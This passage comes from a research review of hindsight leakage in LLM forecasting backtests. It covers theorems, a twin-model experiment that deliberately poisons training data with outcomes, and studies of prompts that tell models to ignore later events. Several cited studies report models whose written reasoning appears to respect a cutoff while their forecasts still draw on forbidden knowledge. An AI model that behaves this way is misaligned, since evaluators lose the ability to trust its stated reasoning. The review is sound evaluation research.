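Here c is the crowd's probability, P is the model's probability and Y is the outcome, 1 or 0. A positive s means the model beat the crowd. Using the crowd as a baseline helps adjust for some periods being harder to forecast than others.

Four of the five models, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6, did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have flagged all four for leakage. The fifth, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of 0.017, which was not significant.

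The gaps probably arose because the models knew more about times close to their cutoffs. MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on that period, from March to July 2026, every gap shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The gaps seem to have depended on the length of the test period rather than on the model.

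Testing a model only on events after its training cutoff avoids the problem but leaves few questions. Paleka and colleagues found that the time between a model's cutoff and its release has been shrinking, while new models replace old ones more quickly. The questions are also mostly short-term, and a model that forecasts next month well may not forecast next year well.

### What a backtest cannot identify

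Zhang and Stadie's proof that a backtest alone can't separate leakage from honest knowledge starts with the model's observed errors. Let G be the time from the cutoff to the date a question resolves, so that G is negative for events before the cutoff. Let X be a measure of the question's difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast. The backtest provides the average squared error for questions of each difficulty and date:

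m(x, g) = E[(P − Y)² | X = x, G = g]

This observed error combines two unknown quantities:

m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g)

Here m₀ is the honest error, which the model would have made using only legitimate information. L is the reduction in error due to leakage. It is zero for events after the cutoff and at least zero for events before it. The inflation of the score is the average reduction before the cutoff:

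B = E[m₀(X, G) − m(X, G) | G < 0]

The theorem is that the data allow any value of B in the range

0 ≤ B ≤ E[1 − m(X, G) | G < 0]

The observed error before the cutoff, m, is consistent with any reduction from leakage between 0 and 1 − m. If the honest error was h, where h is any value from m to 1, then leakage reduced it by h − m, leaving the observed error m.

If a model's Brier score before the cutoff is 0.12, for example, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88. The top of that range is absurd, since without later knowledge the model would have to be always certain and always wrong. If we assume it would have done no worse than someone who always answers 50%, the range is still 0 to 0.13. Adding questions would make the 0.12 more precise, but it would not show how much later knowledge had lowered the score.

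The theorem gives such a wide range because it assumes almost nothing about how honest performance changes over time. The results for the four models are a good reason not to assume that it stays constant, although that assumption would let a researcher calculate leakage directly from the scores on each side of the cutoff. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a test is clean either, because honest performance may have been weaker on the earlier questions and leakage may have raised those scores.

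### How much a partial memory is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to gain a large advantage. Zhang and Stadie represent a partial memory as a pull from the honest forecast, H, towards the outcome:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

The pull w is 0 if the model uses no later knowledge and 1 if it simply repeats the outcome. Subtracting Y from both sides gives

P − Y = (1 − w)(H − Y)

The squared error with leakage is therefore (1 − w)²b₀, where b₀ = (H − Y)² is the honest squared error. The saving is the difference between the two:

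b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ · w(2 − w)

If a forecast made without knowledge of the outcome gives a 30% chance to an event that happens, its squared error is 0.7² = 0.49. If memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the squared error falls to 0.35² = 0.1225. This is a 75% reduction, because halving the distance to the truth divides the squared error by four.

| Pull towards the outcome (w) | Forecast | Squared error | Share of the full gain |
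|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.4900 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.3969 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.2401 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
| 0.8 | 86% | 0.0196 | 96% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Someone who reads a forecast of 65% alongside the model's reasons may well see a sensible, cautious judgement, even if the forecast draws on memory of the outcome.

The formula also implies that leakage matters most for surprising events. If the honest forecast had been 90%, its error would have been only 0.01, so even perfect memory of the outcome could not have reduced the error by more than that. Two tests with the same share of leaked questions can therefore have very different inflation, depending on how surprising the leaked outcomes were.

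One weakness is that the formula assumes later knowledge always pulls a forecast towards the truth. It therefore describes outcome recall better than period association, which can also pull a forecast away from the truth.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Zhang and Stadie developed two methods that use information from outside the backtest. Each also needs an assumption about how leak-free performance changes over time.

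The first looks for a jump at a known cutoff. Honest knowledge should fade gradually from one week to the next, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If so, a sudden rise in error at that date measures leakage:

J = error just after the cutoff − error just before it

Economists call this a regression discontinuity. The method measures leakage only near the cutoff, where it may be unusually weak because people have had little time to write about the latest outcomes before developers collect the training text. Some events just after the cutoff, such as an election with one-sided polls, are also almost settled before it. Both problems make the jump smaller, so a small jump doesn't rule out more leakage among older events.

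The second method, which economists call difference in differences, compares the tested model with a clean control, a model that can't have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the tested model's Brier score worsens from 0.10 before its cutoff to 0.16 after it, while the control's worsens from 0.17 to 0.19 over the same questions. The control's change of 0.02 estimates how much the tested model's score would have worsened without leakage, so the remaining 0.04 is the estimate of leakage. Adding this to the tested model's score before the cutoff gives an adjusted score of 0.14.

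The control doesn't have to be as accurate as the tested model, but without leakage, both models' performance must change by the same amount between the two periods. This is hard to guarantee. A very weak control may be about equally bad in both periods, and the method would then count the tested model's entire legitimate advantage on recent events as leakage.

### Planting leakage on purpose

To check these methods, Zhang and Stadie created leakage of a known size. They trained two copies of a Qwen base model on the same ordinary text, mixed with news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. One model's documents stated the outcomes, while the other's covered the same topics with the outcomes removed. Each question's document appeared 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 times in the training data, with the number chosen at random.

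The outcomes made the forecasts look better, and the effect grew with the number of copies of them. With no copies, the twin models' Brier scores differed by 0.003, which was not significant. The gap was about 0.01 with one copy, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. The twins came from the same base model and gained similar background knowledge, so the outcomes themselves are the best explanation for the gap.

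The gains were also largest on the hardest questions, as the formula predicts. With 64 copies, the Brier score improved by 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions but by only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. However, the gain on the hardest questions was smaller than the formula predicted, apparently because the model made less use of what it had read about them.

The jump method detected the planted leakage but overestimated its size. At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the model that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for its twin, which had not, while the actual inflation averaged 0.024 per question. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the outcomes in the documents were "no", and the model had become more inclined to answer no to everything. This did little harm before the cutoff, where most answers were no, but it made the later forecasts worse and so enlarged the jump.

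Training a model on how some events ended also changed its forecasts of others. On 543 later questions that neither model had read about, the model trained on outcomes gave "yes" an average probability almost 10 percentage points lower than the otherwise identical model did. This resembles the effect of selective reporting more than that of overstated foreseeability, because the model had learned a misleading base rate. Zhang and Stadie point out that the effect may be much weaker in ordinary training, where the text is more varied.

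The experiment used one base model and a light form of further training. Evidence from full training comes from the Hubble models, whose developers inserted test questions and answers into the training text a known number of times. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the results and found that 16 copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. The questions tested general knowledge and reasoning rather than forecasting, so this result supports the importance of repetition but not the particular numbers for forecasting.

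### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie then looked for leakage in models that companies had released. They first used the control method on five models that seemed to do better on questions resolving before July 2025, with GPT-5 as the control. The table shows differences in Brier score, and positive numbers suggest leakage. The last column gives the smallest effect the test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

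| Model | Unadjusted gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly positive. The two most negative gaps are significant, which suggests that using GPT-5 as the control may remove too much. When Zhang and Stadie used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, the estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055 but remained insignificant. Qwen3.5's training probably continued past July 2025, so the test would miss leakage that was equally strong before and after that date.

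The jump method gave one clear sign of leakage, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models made before the outcomes were known, so those forecasts can't contain leakage. GPT-5.5's advantage over them fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). At dates with no cutoff, the jumps were no larger than 0.048.

This is good evidence of leakage, but the estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff two months earlier didn't produce the result expected from a single cutoff in December, although that comparison had just 18 earlier questions. GPT-5.5's jump relative to models from other companies was 0.034 and not significant, but those models had cutoffs in January 2026, so their training data may have included some of the same outcomes. Given what happened with the twins, subtracting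 0.078 from all of GPT-5.5's earlier results would also be a mistake, because the jump applies only near the cutoff and may include side effects.

The jump method detected no significant leakage at the cutoffs of three other models, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4. It did detect leakage on programming problems with known release dates, where other researchers had already documented it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had jumps of about 9 percentage points at their own cutoffs and no significant jumps at the other dates tested. The result for Claude became marginal after adjusting for problem difficulty.

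These tests could easily miss leakage large enough to change a ranking. On one set of ForecastBench questions, *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.108, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.122, and the median forecasts of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.111. None of the forecasting tests could reliably detect an inflation of 0.04, which is almost three times the difference between the best and worst of these scores.

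### How a backtest can hide overconfidence

Leakage affects calibration as well as accuracy. Suppose a model without leakage forecasts 50% for each of a large set of events and half of them happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. If partial recall moves each forecast halfway to the outcome, the model gives 75% to every event that happens and 25% to every event that doesn't. It then looks badly underconfident on a reliability diagram, because the observed frequencies for those forecasts are 100% and 0%.

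The same thing happens with other forecasts if those made without later knowledge are calibrated and the pull is the same for every question. A useful measure here is the covariance between the forecast P and its error Y − P, which is zero for a calibrated forecaster. It is positive if outcomes tend to exceed high forecasts and fall short of low ones, which is underconfidence, and negative if the forecasts are too extreme.

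From the earlier equation for partial recall, Y − P = (1 − w)(Y − H), so

Cov(P, Y − P) = (1 − w) · Cov((1 − w)H + wY, Y − H)

If H is calibrated, its covariance with its own error Y − H is zero. The covariance of Y with that error is the average of H(1 − H), the variance of an event that has probability H. This leaves

Cov(P, Y − P) = w(1 − w) · E[H(1 − H)]

which is positive whenever w is between 0 and 1, unless every honest forecast was already certain. It is largest when the pull is halfway, and it vanishes when the model recalls every outcome perfectly.

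This apparent underconfidence can cancel real overconfidence. The table shows what happens to Bold, the overconfident forecaster in the ten-question example, when memory moves each forecast halfway to the outcome.

| Questions | Happened? | Honest forecast | Forecast with partial recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Yes | 95% | 97.5% |
| 5 | No | 95% | 47.5% |
| 6 | Yes | 5% | 52.5% |
| 7–10 | No | 5% | 2.5% |

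Bold's Brier score improves from 0.1825 to 0.0456, and its calibration also appears to improve. If a reliability diagram groups forecasts between 40% and 60% together, questions 5 and 6 have an average forecast of 50%, and one of the two events happened, so that group has no calibration error. The other forecasts are underconfident by only 2.5 points. The expected calibration error therefore falls from 0.15 to 0.02. But on new events, where there is nothing to recall, Bold would again forecast 95% when it should forecast 80%.

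A weaker memory would be enough to hide the problem from the covariance measure. For Bold's honest forecasts, the covariance with their errors is −0.0675, and the covariance of the outcomes with those errors is 0.115. The two effects cancel when

(1 − w) × 0.0675 = w × 0.115

which gives a pull of about 0.37. In the twin experiment, Zhang and Stadie estimated average pulls from 0.23 to 0.42, so this is a realistic strength for partial recall.

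In that experiment, though, recall did not completely hide the overconfidence. The covariance stayed negative for both twins, with and without planted outcomes, because the models' forecasts were so extreme. The expected positive covariance, 0.0069, appeared only after Zhang and Stadie corrected for overconfidence and subtracted the clean twin's result. For questions without planted documents, the corrected covariance was not significantly different from zero. So the evidence supports the direction of the effect, but how much overconfidence it hides depends on how overconfident the model was to begin with.

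Leakage may lead developers to correct underconfidence that isn't real. They sometimes adjust cautious forecasts by moving them towards 0 or 1, as *AIA Forecaster* does. If they choose the size of the adjustment using a backtest with leakage, it will be too large and will make forecasts of new events more overconfident.

Choosing the model with the best score can also favour overconfidence, even when nothing leaks. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions from one period depend on the same event, such as a presidential election. Suppose the election is a toss-up, and each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving "yes" if one candidate wins and a one-third chance if the other does. A calibrated forecaster gives 50% every time and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first candidate will win gives 67%, and expects a score of 0.222 if that candidate wins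 and 0.333 if the other does.

The gamble is worse on average, at 0.278. But if a different model bets on each candidate, adding enough questions from the same period makes it almost certain that one of them will beat the calibrated model. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own as-of date, so that one lucky guess can't decide the ranking.

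## Does telling a model to ignore what happened later work?

Telling a model to ignore what happened later reduces hindsight leakage but doesn't remove it. The approach is attractive because few events after a model's training cutoff have resolved, and an instruction that fully worked would let researchers test models on decades of earlier elections, wars and recessions. *Fake Date Tests* points out that economists who backtest models often rely on such an instruction already.

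### Nine models and a cutoff of January 2023

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before April 2024, the earliest knowledge cutoff among the models, so every model could have read the answers. The other 276 resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. They reasoned that if the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on both sets.

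Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the earlier questions. The instruction made those scores worse, as intended, but closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for models to suppress. The remaining gap averaged about 0.07 across the nine models.

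Asking the models to reason step by step made little further difference. The gap was also larger in the three models Li and colleagues classed as reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems in writing (0.086, compared with 0.064 in the other six).

The written reasoning almost always appeared to follow the instruction. An automatic check found no reference to later events in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers, and people agreed with this check on 94% of a small sample. One exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which predicted with certainty that a new country would join NATO in 2023 because Turkey and Hungary had already ratified. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine in 2023 is harder to judge. It cited the history of similar conflicts, suggested a starting point of 10–20%, and then gave 4%. A good forecaster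 could have reached 4% without knowing the outcome, so the reasoning doesn't show whether knowledge of the outcome affected the estimate.

The evidence that reasoning training makes leakage worse is weak. The reasoning group had only three models, and most models in the other group had earlier cutoffs, so they had probably read less about how the events of 2023 turned out. The other group also included two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released as reasoning models.

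### Leakage or harder questions?

The main gap comes from comparing different questions from different times, and Zhang and Stadie proved that such a comparison can't by itself separate leakage from recency. But a gap caused by recency is more of a problem here than in an ordinary backtest, because a model told to use only knowledge from before 2023 shouldn't use background knowledge from 2024 either.

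But because the date is fixed, a model that followed the instruction perfectly would be forecasting at most 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and at least two years ahead on the later ones. It would probably do worse on the later questions, so some gap could remain even if the instruction worked.

To check whether the later questions were harder, Li and colleagues examined the forecasts people made on Metaculus in the first two weeks of each question. These had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one, a much smaller gap than the models'. This is good evidence that the two sets were similarly difficult for people at the time. However, those people had current news for both sets, so the comparison doesn't account for the longer forecasts a model would have to make if it followed the instruction.

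The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a late enough cutoff to have read the outcomes, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff in September 2024, did not. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21, so it doesn't seem to be the better forecaster in general. Using GPT-5.1 as a control gives a leakage estimate of about 0.09:

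(0.23 − 0.136) − (0.21 − 0.204) = 0.088

This comparison is the study's best evidence that the instruction failed. Both models answered the same questions, so neither the difficulty of the questions nor the length of the forecast can explain the difference. But comparing two models can't establish how large the leakage is. Li and colleagues don't give the number of questions or any margin of error, and they treat the cutoff as the only relevant difference between the models, even though they come from different companies. They also report one of 20 possible comparisons of this kind, since by their list of cutoffs, four of the nine models could have read the outcomes from late 2024 and five could not.

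They also found that each model's score worsened sharply at its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. Harder questions are an unlikely explanation, because the questions would have to become harder at each model's cutoff. Still, a rise of 0.17 from 0.136 would take DeepSeek to about 0.31, well above its later average of 0.23, so part of that jump may be chance. Some leakage very likely survived the instruction, but the finding that 52% of the gap remained is only a rough guide to how much.

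### Forgetting or pretending?

People also find it hard to set aside a known outcome, as Fischhoff's second experiment suggested. A model may instead refuse to answer, or work out what someone who didn't know the outcome would say.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for past US economic growth and told it to use nothing from after 2010. When the instruction appeared only in the system message (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), GPT-4o correctly placed growth above or below 2.5% in 98% of the quarters after 2010. When they repeated the instruction in the user's message, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 quarters and got 9 of the other 13 right. Neither result is a useful test of forecasting, because the first is almost certainly recall and the second consists mostly of refusals.

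Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* that models leaked less when a prompt explicitly banned later information than when it said "Assume today is May 1, 2009". Putting the restriction before the question also worked better than putting it after. They conclude that prompts steer a model towards a period without making it check whether each fact was available then, and they propose retraining models to make that check.

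A model can suppress a fact more easily than the fact's consequences. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of asking a model with a cutoff of 2018 in which year Tokyo would host the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that the pandemic would delay the games until 2021. The model has to ignore the pandemic, which the question doesn't mention, as well as the actual date of the games. Across three models, cutoff prompts succeeded on about 82.5% of direct questions about facts but only 19.2% of questions like this one. Forecasting questions are more like the second kind, because later events can affect an answer in many ways that the question doesn't mention.

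Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 71% and OpenAI's o3 on about 51%, compared with about 17% for GPT-4o. These results can be consistent with *Simulated Ignorance Fails* because the two studies measure different things. In the Olympics question, a model can remember the delay and still work out that someone in 2018 would have said 2020. A model asked for the probability of a ceasefire has no such obvious answer to give.

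In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the prompts with two short steps. The model states its cutoff in one sentence, then recalls some relevant facts from before that date, with their years. The table shows the share of indirect questions on which each model chose the answer that fitted the cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff instruction only | With step-by-step reasoning | With both recall steps |
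|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

The recall steps helped all three models, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o much worse, perhaps because the reasoning brought up later events. But even in the best result in the table, about 30% of the answers were wrong, although all the models could answer the questions correctly without a cutoff.

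Asai and colleagues also asked Llama whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The recall steps raised its success rate from 72.0% to 89.5%. The correct answer was always "no", so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%. The test measures compliance with the cutoff, which doesn't necessarily make a model a good forecaster.

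In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and counted a prediction as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. Telling GPT-4o not to use later information reduced its leakage from 87% to 7%. But the average gap between its predictions and human analysts' forecasts rose from $72 to $491, so it must have given many implausible answers. With the same instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro's leakage fell from 36% to 6%, while its average gap rose only from $78 to $85.

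The same instruction barely affected Gemini when Liu and colleagues asked it for the exact dates of unpredictable events, such as disasters. For events a week after the as-of date, it gave the right date about 97% of the time without the instruction and 98% with it. Asking it to check its answer for later information and try again reduced that rate to 20%. Checking did not help GPT-4o when it had to list notable research papers published before a certain date. About 81% of its valid answers were papers from after that date, with or without the check.

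Zhang and colleagues automate this kind of checking. Their system examines the date of each claim in a model's answer and has the model rewrite the answer using only the claims that pass. The loss of accuracy varies by task, depending on how much the original answers relied on later information. Like their measure of leakage, the system misses knowledge that the model doesn't write down.

### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

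Alexander Eliseev and Sergei Seleznev of the Bank of Russia designed *Fake Date Tests* to detect such hidden knowledge. They gave three models the latest US growth, inflation and interest rate and asked for forecasts a year ahead. In one prompt, they gave the real date, such as November 15, 2008, and told the model to use no knowledge from after November 2005. In the other, they kept the figures and the restriction but changed the date to February 15, 2030. A model that followed the restriction would use no information specific to either date, so its forecasts should be the same for both prompts.

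All three models failed, and their forecasts under the real date and the 2030 date differed especially widely around the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. The figures for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Under the real date, the models usually read these figures as the start of a recession, and their forecasts were lower than under the 2030 date, when they focused more on inflation. Kimi-K2 often openly mentioned events from between 2005 and 2008. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave an argument that seemed to need no forbidden knowledge, and only the comparison with 2030 made the argument suspicious.

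A similar failure occurred with the figures for May 2021. All three models forecast higher growth under the real date because they recognised the recovery from the pandemic. Most of the Qwen3 answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read mentioned the recovery as information the model wasn't allowed to use.

Forecasts could differ for other reasons, such as a model treating 2030 as unusual in itself. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts under various future dates up to 2035. These usually differed from each other much less than forecasts under real dates differed from those under fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month, but its forecasts under real and fake dates still differed when both dates fell in the same month.

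A model might also have misread the prompt and treated the forecast date as its cutoff. When Eliseev and Seleznev made the two dates the same, the forecasts still differed, but the models could then legitimately use what people knew in November 2008. So neither version of the test isolates knowledge of the outcome. Eliseev and Seleznev read some of the answers closely and found that the models rarely mentioned anything from after the forecast date, but a Qwen3 forecast for August 2008 cited the collapse in oil prices later that year. The results are better evidence of period association than of outcome recall, and they don't show how much either improved the models' accuracy.

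### Hiding the names

Researchers can remove the details that might trigger a model's memory instead of telling the model to ignore it. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (Glasserman and Lin, 2023) replaced company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". GPT-3.5 then judged whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, and Glasserman and Lin simulated trading on its answers.

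On dates before the model's cutoff, trades based on the anonymous headlines earned higher returns than trades based on the originals. Glasserman and Lin had expected the opposite, because memory could help the model with the original headlines. They reasoned that memory of what the shares did next could only have helped, so general knowledge of the companies must have done more harm than that memory did good. For example, a model that knows Google did well in 2019 may read good news into a headline that only announces the date of its results. After the cutoff, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that most of the harmful knowledge concerned later events. If so, period association made the forecasts worse.

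Removing names can also remove useful evidence. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, point out that 10,000 layoffs may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good one at a profitable technology company. They had GPT-4o mini read earnings calls from after its cutoff and score the risk that the company's credit rating would fall within a year. With the original text, a one-standard-deviation increase in the model's risk score was associated with a 6.1-point rise in the chance of a downgrade. The rise was 4.7 points when software replaced names, numbers and other details with placeholders, and 4.9 points when a language model masked the text and, where necessary, paraphrased it.

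The model couldn't have known these outcomes, so the difference must come from lost information rather than reduced leakage. A backtest that does worse without names is therefore weak evidence that the original result depended on memory. Most of the lost information was in numbers and in the names of companies and people. Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to missing or different evidence, and the rest to the model interpreting the same passages differently.

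Anonymisation also doesn't reliably hide a company. GPT-4o mini named 67% of the companies after the simple replacement and 9% after the more thorough method. The 9% figure may be too low for a backtest, because the calls took place after the model's cutoff. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues used a similar method on calls from before GPT-4o's cutoff, the model identified 66% of large companies and 32% of small ones. It also recalled large companies' share prices more accurately, with an average error of 3.6% over the most recent ten years, compared with 9.8% for small companies. Hiding names therefore seems to work least well for the companies the model recalls best.

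## Are models overconfident about events they cannot have seen?

Models are often overconfident about events after their knowledge cutoffs, but less so than the most striking published result suggests, and some forecasting systems are too cautious. Forecasts of these events are the main test of whether models overstate how foreseeable events are, because the models can't recall the outcomes. But post-training, the wording of the request and the choice of questions can also make a model overconfident, so overconfidence alone doesn't show that hindsight text is the cause.

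### The KalshiBench result

KalshiBench, which Nel published in December 2025, tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs, although two of those cutoffs were in October. The short gap matters little here, because a model that partly recalls the outcomes tends to look underconfident rather than overconfident.

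Of the 300 events, 40% happened, so a forecaster who always answered 40% would have had a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly better, at 0.227, and the other four models did much worse. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.120 for Claude to 0.395 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On 104 questions, GPT-5.2 gave probabilities of at least 90%, averaging 95.9%, but only 33.7% of those events happened. Nel reports this as a 62-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and names hindsight leakage, in the sense of learned seasonal and recurring patterns, as one possible cause.

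These figures are hard to reconcile with the models' yes-or-no answers. GPT-5.2's answers were right 65.3% of the time, and it would be strange if the events that such a model called nearly certain happened less often than the average event.

### A percentage with two meanings

The likely explanation is that the percentage meant one thing in GPT-5.2's answers and another in the scoring program. The prompt asked for "yes" or "no", followed by a number for the model's "confidence that the answer is 'yes'". But the prompt then told the model that if it was 70% confident, it should be correct about 70% of the time, which describes confidence in whichever answer it chose.

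A model that gives an event a 10% chance should write "no, 10" if the number means the probability of "yes", and "no, 90" if it means the probability that the model's answer is correct. Nel scored every number as the probability of "yes". If the event didn't happen, "no, 10" would have a squared error of 0.01 and "no, 90" would have one of 0.81, although both express the same belief.

GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50%, so it was almost certainly reporting confidence in its answers. The table shows the same check for the other models. The gap is the model's average confidence in the side it favoured minus its accuracy, in percentage points.

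| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published calibration error | Gap | Published Brier score | Recalculated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 4.5 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 9.4 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 12.3 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 14.8 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 16.0 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

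Only Claude's numbers look consistent with its answers. DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen seem to have switched between the two meanings from question to question.

The gap avoids this problem because "no, 10" and "no, 90" both count as 90% confidence in "no". Nel used the same method for a separate table of average confidence, which is 80.1% for GPT-5.2. Its accuracy is 65.3%, so it is overconfident by about 15 points overall. The same table shows that GPT-5.2 was wrong in 27.7% of the cases where its confidence exceeded 90%, so the gap in those cases is about 24 points rather than 62.

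The published averages are also enough to estimate what the Brier scores would have been. Let c be the model's confidence in its answer, and let r be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then

mean of (c − r)² = mean of c² − 2 × mean of cr + mean of r

For GPT-5.2, this is 0.662 − 1.069 + 0.653 = 0.246, compared with the published 0.433. By this calculation, Claude and DeepSeek beat the base rate's 0.24, Kimi roughly matches it, and GPT-5.2 and Qwen are slightly worse. The calculation assumes that each number expressed confidence in the chosen answer, whichever way round the model wrote it.

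Some overconfidence remains after this correction. With 300 questions, chance could move a model's accuracy by about 5 points in either direction. Claude's average gap is within that margin, but the other four models' gaps are well outside it. When the models were more than 90% confident, their error rates ranged from 14.7% (DeepSeek) to 32.4% (Qwen), with Claude at 20.8%. A calibrated forecaster would be wrong in fewer than 10% of such cases, so all five models were overconfident when they were most certain.

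Claude's calibration error was 0.120, while Nel says that superforecasters typically achieve 0.03 to 0.05. The comparison is not fair, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 300 forecasts evenly over ten groups would have an average calibration error of about 0.06 by chance. Part of Claude's 0.120 is therefore probably noise.

### Three thousand Polymarket questions

Li and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in a larger study of Polymarket questions by asking only for the probability of each event. They gave six models 3,000 questions without any search results. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024 and half after June 2025. The table gives the models' Brier scores, and the last row gives the score for always stating the base rate.

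| Model | Resolved by the end of 2024 | Resolved after June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Base rate | 0.233 | 0.216 |

On the later questions, the Claude models beat the base rate by 0.024 to 0.033. They scored worse on the earlier questions, even though their training text could have included the outcomes. This is partly because the earlier questions were harder. Their outcomes were more evenly split, and the two Qwen models, whose training text ended in October 2023 and probably included few of the outcomes, also did worse on them.

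The later questions don't all come after every model's cutoff, though Li and colleagues describe them that way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a cutoff of January 2026, and at least 480 of its 1,152 later questions had resolved by then. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped, since the model did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the same questions. Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, provides the cleanest test and had the best score.

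We found one sign of recall. All four Claude models scored slightly better on heavily traded questions than on thinly traded ones for questions from before the end of 2024, but worse for later questions. We would expect this if the models remembered some famous outcomes, but the differences are small (for Sonnet 4.5, an advantage of 0.026 became a disadvantage of 0.019).

In the earlier Murphy decomposition, poor calibration accounted for only 0.012 of Claude Opus's Brier score of 0.193 on the later questions. This reliability term is an average of squared gaps between the stated probability and the observed frequency, so its square root gives a typical gap of about 11 points, which anyone using the forecasts would notice. Qwen2.5 7B's typical gap must have been at least 13 points, because it scored 0.018 worse than the base rate, which is possible only if its reliability term was at least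 0.018.

These calculations can't show whether the models were overconfident, because squaring the gaps removes their direction. Li and colleagues suggest that the Claude models make similar, cautious forecasts on unfamiliar events. They cite the average correlation between the models' errors, which rose from 0.53 on the earlier questions to 0.75 on the later ones. But models that made the same confident mistakes would also have correlated errors.

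### Forecasts that were too cautious

The developers of *AIA Forecaster* concluded that language models hedge too much. Their system, built on OpenAI's o3, researched each question ten times and averaged the results. They then pushed the averages away from 50% using a form of Platt scaling, a standard correction for miscalibrated probabilities:

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

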